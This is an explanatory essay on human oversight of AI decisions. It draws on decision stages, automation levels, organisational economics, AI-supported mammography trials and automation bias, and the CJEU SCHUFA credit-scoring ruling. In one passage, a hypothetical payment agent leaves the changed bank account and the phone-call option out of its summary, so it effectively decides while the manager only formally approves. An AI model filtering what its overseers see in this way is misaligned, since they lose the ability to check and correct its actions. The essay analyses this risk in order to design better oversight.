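# Human oversight of AI decisions, from observation to audit

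## The stages of a decision and the roles people and machines take in it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. Hospitals, lenders, armed forces and software companies all use it in some form, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines it as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors an automated decision-making system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight more strictly, by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that a bad design can leave people responsible for preventing harm without any real means of doing so.

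Neither definition specifies when in a decision the person is involved. Someone who picks one of three options a machine has drawn up is an overseer, and so is someone who approves a choice already made or reads the log a month later. Their power over the outcome differs greatly, and is easier to compare if we divide the decision into seven stages: observation, estimation, planning, decision, approval, action and audit. This sequence is an analytical tool that combines two models from engineering with one from the economics of organisations, not an official standard or a single author's scheme. Other divisions are possible. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and they also offer their terms as a working vocabulary.

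### One payment, seven stages

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as email and online banking, to help pay its bills. A timber supplier sends an invoice for €48,000 and offers a 2 per cent discount (€960) for payment within the week. The same morning, an email arrives, apparently from the supplier, with details of a new bank account.

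*Observation* means collecting data about the situation. The agent gathers the invoice, the purchase order, the warehouse's delivery record and the email. *Estimation* means judging from the data what is true or likely. The agent estimates a 97 per cent chance that the new account belongs to the supplier. *Planning* means generating and comparing possible actions. The agent could pay the new account today, wait until the due date, or hold the money and telephone the supplier on the number in the old contract.

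The *decision* is the choice that settles which action will follow unless someone intervenes. Suppose the agent decides to pay today. That would be a poor decision based on a reasonable estimate, because a 3 per cent chance of losing €48,000 is an expected loss of €1,440, which is more than the discount, and a telephone call costs almost nothing. It is useful to keep the stages separate because errors at different stages need different remedies.

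*Approval* is a separate consent required before the chosen action may go ahead, which the company's finance manager might have to give. The *action* is the bank transfer. *Audit* is examination after the action by someone who can demand reasons and bring about consequences. For instance, an internal auditor might ask why nobody phoned the supplier, and could cut off the agent's access to the bank. Someone who reads a log without these powers is only observing the past.

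These stages involve four roles. A *proposer* puts forward a possible action. A *recommender* advises which proposal to choose but cannot authorise it. An *approver* gives or withholds the consent an action needs before it can go ahead. A *veto holder* can stop an action that would otherwise go ahead without further consent. One party can hold several roles. For example, the agent is both a proposer and a recommender when it lists three options and marks one as best.

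Job titles are a bad guide to who holds which role. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) point out in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, a framework for research teams that include AI agents, that an agent labelled "critic" may identify a problem and still have no authority to stop the work. They attach authority to particular acts, such as proposing, recommending, approving or stopping, so one must ask about each separately. If the furniture maker installs a second program that screens invoices for fraud and can only raise a flag, that program is a recommender.

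### Four ways of dividing the work

Now let the email be a forgery, and run the payment under four arrangements.

A person may make the decision with advice from the AI. The agent sends the finance manager its three options and its recommendation. She chooses and makes the transfer herself, without needing anyone else's consent. If she is on holiday, the bill goes unpaid. She may well catch the forgery, since the telephone call is one of the options, but only if she reads past the recommendation.

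The AI may make the decision and ask a person to approve it. Here, the agent decides to pay today and asks the manager for consent. This arrangement is called *human in the loop* because the action waits for a person. The manager can only approve or refuse the one proposal. Refusing keeps the money in the company's account but does not by itself trigger the telephone call. If she is absent, the money is still safe, but the company loses the discount.

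With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, the agent announces at one o'clock that it will pay at three, and the payment goes through unless the manager vetoes it in time. If the manager spends those two hours in a meeting, €48,000 goes to a thief. The Patriot air defence system can run on the same principle, with a far shorter window for a veto.

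A person may also set the rules beforehand and audit afterwards. Months ago the manager authorised the agent to pay any invoice of up to €50,000 that matched a purchase order and a delivery record. This invoice matches both, and her rule doesn't cover changed bank accounts, so the agent pays within seconds and she discovers the loss in her month-end review. Her rule governed the payment and she can change it after the review, so it seems too strong to call her out of the loop altogether, as some engineers would.

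| Stage | Person decides on AI advice | AI decides, person approves | AI acts unless vetoed | Rules beforehand, audit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Estimation | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Planning | AI; manager can add options | AI | AI | AI, within the rules |
| Decision | Manager | AI | AI | AI, within the rules |
| Approval | None | Manager | None; manager holds a veto | None for the single payment |
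| Action | Manager | AI | AI, after two hours | AI |
| Audit | Internal auditor | Internal auditor | Internal auditor | Manager |

An audit cannrecover the €48,000, but it can reveal problems that no one approving single payments could see. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone halts or corrects a single output before harm occurs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies the system's behaviour over many cases and has it redesigned or retrained. They add compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. In their example, unfairness between groups of people shows up in the aggregate over days or weeks. Similarly, a manager who approves payments one at a time could fail to notice that the agent consistently pays one supplier early.

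The top two rows of the table are the same in every arrangement. Even in the one that gives the manager the most power, she works from material the agent collected and judged.

### Ten levels of automation

The distinction between approving and vetoing is nearly fifty years old. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, an MIT report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

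In the short version that later authors usually reprint, the computer offers no help at level 1, a complete set of options at level 2, a few options at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts automatically. From level 7 it acts first. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human. The arrangement in which the furniture maker's manager decides on advice corresponds roughly to levels 3 and 4. The arrangement with rules and audit corresponds to level 7 if the agent reports every payment, and to level 8 if it only answers questions.

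At both levels 5 and 6, the machine finds the options, selects one and carries it out. At level 5 it acts only if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action. Someone who pays no attention therefore blocks all payments at level 5, good and bad, and none at level 6. Neither default is safer in general. For a timber bill, a day's delay does little harm and a wrong transfer is expensive, which favours requiring approval. When delay can kill, as it can under missile attack, the case for a veto is much stronger.

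This assumes that an inattentive approver does nothing, so the protective default works only if approving a request takes some thought. If it doesn't, an approver with a queue of requests may click "approve" just to clear the screen, and level 5 then lets through everything that level 6 would.

The wording of level 6 also changed as the list became shorter. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the original three-page table, where the computer selects an action and "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". The shorter version gives the human only a restricted time. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the original wording implies that a person monitors the machine as it proceeds and has a function for stopping it, yet the table's list of functions includes no stop function. A veto is therefore useful only if the person is notified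 in time, pays attention during the window, and has a control that halts the action.

The original table covers only "a single elemental decisive step". One transfer is such a step, but an agent's month of work in the accounts department contains thousands of them, and a single number for the whole month would hide most of what matters. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected (Shneiderman, 2020, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*).

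Shneiderman objects more fundamentally that a single scale from human control to computer automation wrongly implies that more of one must mean less of the other. Surgical robots, for example, are highly automated and let surgeons make finer incisions than they could by hand. He therefore plots automation and human control on two separate axes. Similarly, the payment agent could check every invoice against the supplier's past bank details and show the manager each change, giving her more control than she had when she worked from paper. Shneiderman accepts that some devices, such as airbags and pacemakers, leave no time for human control. For these he asks for extensive testing and monitoring during use.

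### Four functions

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later broke up the single scale in another way, dividing what a system does into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. In the seven-stage sequence, acquisition corresponds to observation, analysis to estimation, decision selection to planning and decision, and implementation to action.

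Four scales instead of one make it possible to describe the furniture maker's choices properly. An agent that reads all the post and scores every invoice, but leaves the choice to the manager, is high on acquisition and analysis and low on selection. An agent that sends the transfers she types in is high only on implementation. The 1978 levels do not easily distinguish such systems, because they describe the relation between person and computer over a whole step.

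The dials are not independent, however. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Before the agent arrived, the manager opened the post and might have noticed an odd sender address. Now she does not open it, so her judgement is worse at the later stages, even though nobody changed those stages. Johnson and colleagues complain that the four functions distinguish kinds of work but overlook how they depend on each other. They also object to treating joint work as a strict sequence, since much of it happens at the same time. This objection applies to seven stages as much as to four, because a manager who watches for two hours with her hand near the stop button is observing and estimating the whole time.

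Neither engineering model has a separate stage for a second party's consent or for an audit. The 1978 table comes closest, because Johnson and colleagues list "approve action" and "tell" among its elements, but both pass between one operator and one computer. The operator who approves is the person the machine works for, and telling her what happened does not make anyone accountable for it. This arrangement suits a pilot steering an underwater vehicle, but not a company where one person spends money, another owns it and a third checks the books.

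### Why organisations separate approval from proposal

For approval and audit the better source is economics. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, wanted to explain why organisations survive in which the people who make important decisions bear little of the financial result. Large companies are the familiar case, since their managers spend the shareholders' money. Fama and Jensen divide the decision process into four steps:

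- *initiation*, the generation of proposals;
- *ratification*, the choice of which proposals to carry out;
- *implementation*, the execution of what someone has ratified;
- *monitoring*, the measurement of how well the decision makers performed, with rewards to match.

Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as decision management, because the same people usually do both. They group ratification and monitoring as decision control. They hypothesise that when decision managers do not bear a major share of the consequences, the organisation will assign decision management and decision control to different people.

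Fama and Jensen start from the fact that contracts cost money to write and enforce. No contract can specify what a manager must do in every situation, so a manager who gains or loses little from the outcome has room to pursue other ends. If the same manager also ratifies the proposals and grades the results, nothing prevents this. Someone else must therefore hold those two steps, and competition eliminates organisations that lack this separation. Fama and Jensen use "separation" to mean that no individual has exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decisions. A person may still manage some decisions and control others.

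Fama and Jensen base their argument on a comparison of institutions. Large corporations, big professional partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits differ in almost every other respect, yet all have some form of board that ratifies and monitors the most important decisions. This shows that the pattern is common, but not how much loss it prevents, and any widespread custom can look efficient if its survival counts as evidence. Still, bookkeepers reached the same conclusion from practice. Fama and Jensen cite the auditors' recommendation that an employee responsible for billing should have no part in receiving or recording customers' payments. At the furniture maker, the equivalent rule would be that whoever sends transfers should not also be able to enter new bank accounts in the supplier list.

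An AI agent fits this theory's premise unusually well, because it owns no part of the company and loses nothing when the money disappears. However, Fama and Jensen had in mind people with interests of their own, and a payment agent can do damage even without such interests, by making a mistake or being deceived by a forged email. Separation also helps against these failures, provided that the approver does not rely on the same forged email.

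The finance manager does not own the company either. She is on a salary, and if she approves a bad payment, most of the loss falls on the owners. For this reason, Fama and Jensen expect large organisations to have a hierarchy in which each layer ratifies and monitors the proposals of the layer below, with a board at the top. Putting a human approver above an AI agent adds one layer to that hierarchy, and somebody still has to check the approver.

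A drawback of separating these roles is that the proposer usually has specific information that the ratifier usually lacks. Fama and Jensen use this term for detailed knowledge that is hard to transfer from one person to another. In the payment example, the agent has processed the email's full header, the supplier's past invoices and forty earlier messages. The manager has no time to read all of this, but a summary may leave out the one odd detail.

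Fama and Jensen conclude that when one or a few people have all the relevant knowledge, it is more efficient to let them both manage and control decisions. Such organisations guard against abuse by making those people the owners. In law and accountancy partnerships, small teams take most decisions about a case themselves because they know the client, and the partners share the liability. A company cannot make an AI agent an owner, though it may make the agent's vendor or its own manager bear the loss.

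Large organisations, where knowledge is scattered, have a different remedy. They delegate control as well as management to people who already know the relevant facts. The right approver for the timber invoice may be the buyer who has dealt with the supplier for twenty years, rather than the finance manager, because the buyer would immediately notice that a sudden change of bank was strange.

### Formal and effective decisions

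Fama and Jensen define ratification as a choice among proposals, but in a large office it can also mean signing off on a choice already made. The *formal decision* belongs to whoever has the authority on paper, while the *effective decision* is made at the point that settles the outcome. The two often coincide, but when they do not, the table of stages is misleading about who is in charge. European courts and regulators have faced the same problem in deciding whether a credit score is already a decision.

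Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, turned the difference into a model, with "real authority" as their term for effective control. A principal has the right to decide. An agent looks for a good project and suggests one. The principal can investigate for herself, and with probability *E* she becomes fully informed and picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. The agent becomes informed with probability *e*. When only the agent is informed, the principal accepts the agent's suggestion, which is worth on average a fraction α of *B* to her. The closer their interests, the closer α is to 1. When neither knows anything, nothing happens. With *g*(*E*) as the cost of her investigation, her expected payoff is

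*E* · *B* + (1 − *E*) · *e* · α · *B* − *g*(*E*).

It is rational for an uninformed principal to accept the agent's suggestion unexamined, because overruling it would risk picking something worse. The agent then has real authority in a share (1 − *E*) · *e* of all cases, though it has no formal authority. If, hypothetically, the finance manager looks into one payment in ten (*E* = 0.1) and the agent is well informed 95 times in a hundred (*e* = 0.95), the agent's proposal settles about 86 per cent of the cases, although the manager formally decides all of them.

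The formula also shows how much the principal gains from checking more carefully. If the agent's effort stays fixed, a small increase in *E* is worth *B* · (1 − *e* · α) to her, not counting the extra effort itself. With *e* and α both at 0.95, that is about a tenth of *B*. As the agent gets better and its interests seem to come closer to hers, the benefit of checking shrinks towards zero, so a sensible approver checks a good agent less even if she isn't lazy. This differs from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, although the two look alike to an observer and probably reinforce each other.

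The principal acts on her beliefs about *e* and α, so if the agent is worse than she thinks, or if a forger has found a way to steer it, she will go on signing at the same rate. The version of the model in which she can verify the agent's information also assumes that the agent's favourite project always brings her some gain, which is not true of a transfer to a thief.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions, including overload and urgency, that shift real authority to the subordinate even when the formal right to decide stays where it was. They mention company directors and outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only when the documents arrive and are then usually forced to accept them. The manager with two hundred requests in her queue and a discount that expires tonight is in the same position. Checking more also has a drawback, because an agent who expects to be overruled makes less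 effort to find good projects. This matters with human subordinates, but it is much less clear that it applies to software.

An approver with only two buttons has less power than the principal in this model, who can choose any project once she is informed. Whoever draws up the options can narrow the approver's choice before she sees it. Johnson and colleagues raise this objection to the ranking of the 1978 levels, in which fetching options appears to be a lesser task than selecting one. They ask who holds the power if the party that fetches the options can filter them and the other party has no independent way of knowing what is available. Suppose the manager's screen shows "Holm Timber, €48,000, invoice matched" and leaves out both the new bank account and the option of a telephone call. She makes the formal decision when she clicks, but the agent made the effective decision earlier, when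 it dropped the telephone call from its plan and the account change from its summary.

Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control* uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include people merely as a rubber stamp. Zheng and colleagues argue that approval is meaningful only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and the objections to it, ask for further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation or pass it to someone higher up. They add that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. Printing a confidence score of "97 per cent" next to the payment would not give the manager a real choice, but showing her the changed account and letting her hold the money while somebody telephones to check might.

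The person who seems only to countersign can also be the one who effectively decides. If the manager calls suppliers about changed accounts and regularly stops payments, the agent's "decisions" are closer to proposals, even if the procedure manual lists them as decisions. The effective decision may shift from the manager to the agent if the company doubles the number of invoices, even if the manual stays the same.

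An internal auditor can test this by slipping forged invoices in among the real requests. The share of forgeries the manager stops is her *catch rate*. The auditor also needs to measure her *false-block rate*, the share of acceptable payments she stops, because a manager who refused everything would catch every forgery but leave every supplier unpaid.

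## Breast cancer screening: AI estimates, radiologists decide

Breast screening programmes routinely measure two rates similar to the catch rate and the false-block rate. *Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that screening finds. The *false-positive rate* is the share of women without cancer whom the programme calls back for tests. A missed cancer has more time to grow, while a false alarm causes worry and sometimes a needless biopsy.

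### Two readers and a meeting

At a screening visit a radiographer takes two X-ray images of each breast. In most European programmes two specialists, usually radiologists, then read the images separately. If they disagree about recalling the woman for further tests, colleagues discuss the case until they reach a consensus, or a third reader decides. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest this procedure rather than a single reading. In Britain, according to the official *Arbitration guidance*, some services send disagreements to a third reader and others to a small panel.

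In the seven-stage sequence, taking the images is observation and each reading is an estimation. Planning is minimal because the options hardly vary: a return to routine screening, a recall, or a repeat of a poor image. The decision comes when the two readers agree or when the consensus meeting ends, and the recall is the action. Audit relies heavily on *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds in women whom screening had cleared.

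There is no separate approval stage. The second reader has some of an approver's power, since neither a "recall" nor an "all clear" from the first reader takes effect by itself. But the second reader can also start a recall that the first reader never proposed, which the finance manager cannot do with her two buttons.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measures what a second reader adds, using 99,013 mammograms for which the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. Second reading therefore found 13 per cent more cancers, but it also caused 530 more false alarms and took about 1,200 extra readings for every extra cancer. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so reserving the second reader for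 the women who need one most is appealing.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI-supported mammography screening at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

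The program also marked suspicious areas in examinations scoring 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to switch on the marks only at the end of their own reading. They could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting, and people made every recall decision.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
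| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The last three rows of the table come from the trial's final result, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, and it aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent. It narrowly succeeded, as the rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the control group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from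 0.65 to 1.18. This makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it does not establish that AI support reduces them.

The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because it may include cancers that would never have caused harm. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the interval-cancer rates correspond to only 11 fewer women with interval cancers (about 82 versus 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light before the next round. Some would have been found later, when they were larger, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues give grounds for optimism, since most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours and there was no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive kind that doctors worry most about overtreating.

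### Who gets a second reader

The radiologists decided on every recall, but the program's score determined, before any of them opened the case, how many would examine each woman's images. About 92 per cent of the women in the AI group scored 9 or lower, so one radiologist examined their images.

The trial combines two of the arrangements from the payment example, one inside the other. A person decides whether to recall a woman, with advice from the AI. People also set a rule beforehand for how many readers examine each mammogram, and the AI applies it without anyone approving the result for the individual woman. The trial designers chose the cut-off, but its effects depend on the software. Transpara was calibrated to put about a tenth of examinations in each score band, but only 7.2 per cent of the women in the AI group scored 10, so fewer had a second reader than that design implied.

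A software update can also change how many radiologists read a mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study from 2026, compares the version that MASAI used with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5 per cent. Under MASAI's rule, about one in eight of these cancers would have had a single reader with the older software, and about one in fifteen with the newer.

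Each version gave the top score to only 45 per cent of the interval cancers in the same study. This result is better than it sounds, because two people had already cleared those images (Norway also uses double reading) and some of the tumours were probably not yet visible.

MASAI is good evidence that this allocation, with this cut-off, did no large harm overall. It cannot isolate the effect of the allocation, because the two groups also differed in other ways. Radiologists in the AI group saw scores and marks, and they had instructions to recall the 1 per cent of women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously false. A benefit from the marks could therefore hide a loss from removing the second reader. To separate these effects, a trial would have to randomly assign half of the women with low scores to a second reader. The results may also depend on the setting, which had one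 AI vendor, a low recall rate and sixteen radiologists, most of whom read more than 5,000 examinations a year.

The trial suggests that the radiologists kept effective control over the cases the program flagged. Despite their instructions, they recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women in the top 1 per cent. Radiologists who merely approved the program's output would have recalled nearly all of them.

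It is harder to be confident about the women with low scores. Their single reader knew that the score was low, and Hernström and colleagues intended this knowledge to create a "beneficial bias", making readers slower to raise an alarm where cancer is rare and quicker where it is common. On average this seems to have worked. But when the program misses a cancer and gives a low score, no second reader checks the images, and the only reader is reassured by the score.

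### When the suggestion is wrong

Researchers can deliberately mislead radiologists in an experiment with old images, but not in a screening trial with real patients. The best-known such experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, from 2023, before the MASAI results above. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

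Accuracy rose with experience, but even very experienced radiologists chose the correct category less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose correctly 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones.

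These figures compare radiologists' readings when the AI's suggestions were right and when they were wrong, not readings with and without AI, so we cannot tell how many of the twelve cases the radiologists would have got right unaided. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compares reading with and without AI. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. This time the errors were the product's own. On the 14 cancers it missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with AI.

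The AI's false alarms had no such effect. On 14 healthy cases in which the AI had marked something suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 21 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with AI. The suspicion scores on the display may explain the improvement. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm unaided, but only two did with AI. The program had marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and a score of 35 may well have reassured readers who were already worried.

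Eye-tracking offers a possible mechanism. *Automation bias in action* reports that readers fixated slightly less often on the images of the missed cancers when they had AI (0.44 fixations a second against 0.47). In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. This shift of attention would help when the AI points to the right place and hurt when the cancer is somewhere else. That also makes the British experiment compatible with MASAI, since Taib and colleagues picked nearly a quarter of their cases because the AI had missed a cancer, which is very rare in ordinary screening.

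A study of brain scans also qualifies the 2023 result. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers saw false AI findings of aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these cases as unremarkable without AI and only 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable both times. Experience may protect people better against false alarms than against false reassurance, since an expert can examine a false mark and reject it but has no mark to check when the AI misses something. This is still a guess, because one study had nine readers and the other had ten.

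Wrong AI estimates can also distort decisions about a patient's care after a radiologist has classified the images correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, tested trainee radiologists on both BI-RADS classification and patient management. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they classified correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to fit that estimate. A hospital that checked only whether its radiologists classified images correctly would not notice these changes.

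### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An obvious safeguard is to have radiologists record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *AI can mislead radiologists* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2026) describes an experiment in which Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, and colleagues tested this. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category. The AI's advice came first in some cases and after an initial reading in others.

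The order in which radiologists made their own judgement and saw the AI's advice made very little difference. When they saw the advice first, they followed wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1 per cent). When they saw it second, they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 61 of 180 (33.9 per cent). The comparison is rough, because the second figure counts only mistakes that replaced a correct judgement, while the first includes some that radiologists would have made without the AI. The rates themselves do not apply to a clinic, because half of the women in the test set had cancer and the AI was wrong far more often than a real product would be.

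Showing heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the AI, had a much larger effect, cutting both rates by about half, to 17.8 and 17.2 per cent. But the heatmap session always came last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, nonetheless tells trainees to form their own reading first, and calls this the cheapest protection available. His experiment gives that advice little direct support if the reader can change her mind afterwards. The advice makes more sense if trainees record that first reading. The department can then see every case in which the AI changed a radiologist's mind, and send those cases to a consensus meeting instead of accepting the revised reading.

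MASAI does not show whether the order matters, because its radiologists all saw the score first and the marks last. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* reports that follow-up experiments to the 2025 gaze study have begun, testing whether AI output should appear immediately or only on request. For now, there is no good evidence that order alone makes readers more accurate.

### Why two readers can be worth less than one

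A second reader is valuable because she makes different mistakes from the first. The chance that both miss a cancer is

*P*(both miss) = *P*(first misses) · *P*(second misses, given that the first has missed).

If the two readers' errors are independent, the last term is the second reader's ordinary miss rate. If both follow the same suggestion, the term is 1 whenever that suggestion is wrong, and the second reader adds nothing. The EU rule that two people must separately verify certain biometric matches also depends on their errors being independent.

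In the British experiment, readers without AI missed 29 per cent of the cancers that the program had also missed. If their errors were independent, two such readers would both miss about 8 per cent (0.29 × 0.29) and find 92 per cent between them. Readers with AI missed 61 per cent of these cancers. Two of them would both miss about 37 per cent and find 63 per cent, even if their errors were otherwise independent. That is worse than one reader without AI, who found 71 per cent. Real pairs, with or without AI, would do somewhat worse than these rough estimates because both readers struggle with the same difficult images.

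Human readers also influence each other. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) studied 1.1 million women in England, where some screening centres hide the first reader's verdict from the second and others show it. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending for the first time, the second reader agreed in 74.7 per cent of cases if the verdict was visible and 69.8 per cent if it was hidden. At most centres, agreement between the two readers settles the decision without a consensus discussion. Overall cancer detection did not clearly differ between the two groups of centres, which may also have differed in other ways.

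Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of a programme without arbitration, in which hiding the verdict raised sensitivity from 76 to 83 per cent but led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers in Scotland agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves.

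In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists, acting as second readers, the marks of either an AI or a human first reader. The radiologists were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion when it came from the AI. They also corrected more errors when the researchers told them which kind of first reader they were following. Most of their corrections to the AI's work were of false alarms, which again leaves open how well people notice what an AI has missed. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8 against 85.0 per cent) because the AI raised so many false alarms to begin with.

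A programme can also protect independence by hiding the AI's results from the readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which two radiologists read without seeing those results. Any examination the AI scored above a set risk level went to the consensus meeting, even if both radiologists had cleared it, so the AI could add human scrutiny but not remove it. However, two people still read every image, so the programme gives up the reduction in workload that made MASAI attractive.

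As of July 2026, the European guidelines suggest AI support for double reading and advise against a single reader with AI support. Both recommendations are based on evidence of very low certainty. Most women in MASAI's AI group had their images read by a single radiologist with AI support, which the guidelines advise against. A programme that follows the guidelines could still lose much of the benefit of a second reader if both radiologists look at the same AI output before studying the images.

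## Credit scoring and European law: when the score is already the decision

A bank clerk who doubts a credit score usually can't check it the way a radiologist can check a program's score against the X-ray, because the credit score comes from another company that keeps its method secret. A dispute over one such score led the EU's highest court to consider whether the bank makes the decision or the scoring company has already made it by producing the score.

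### A score of 85.96 per cent

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gathers data on consumers and sells scores to banks and other businesses. A score estimates how likely a person is to do something in future, such as repay a loan. To calculate it, SCHUFA assigns the person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes she will behave as they did.

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score (85.96 per cent, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023) and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors behind the score or their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said that its clients made the actual contract decisions.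 The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

SCHUFA's defence makes some economic sense. Taken at face value, the score means that about 86 in 100 people like OQ would repay. Whether a bank should lend to them depends on what it gains from a good loan (*G*) and loses on a bad one (*L*). With *p* as the probability of repayment, lending pays if *p* · *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *L*, which means that

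*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose a bank would earn €600 if she repaid and lose €6,000 if she defaulted. It should lend only if her probability of repaying is above 90.9 per cent, so it would refuse her. A bank that charged more interest and earned €1,200 would have a threshold of 83.3 per cent and accept her. The same estimate can therefore justify opposite decisions, and the agency doesn't know either bank's figures.

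### Why the Court called the score a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. If a bank's computer rejects an online credit application by itself, the rejection plainly meets these conditions. SCHUFA, however, maintained that it only supplied information.

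In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled against SCHUFA. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. To assess the score's effect, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that banks refuse consumers with an insufficient score a loan in almost all cases. They concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

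The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's act counted as the decision. Someone subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", but SCHUFA could refuse on the ground that it had decided nothing. The bank might owe the applicant this information but generally would not have it. Two companies could therefore avoid explaining a result by dividing the work between them.

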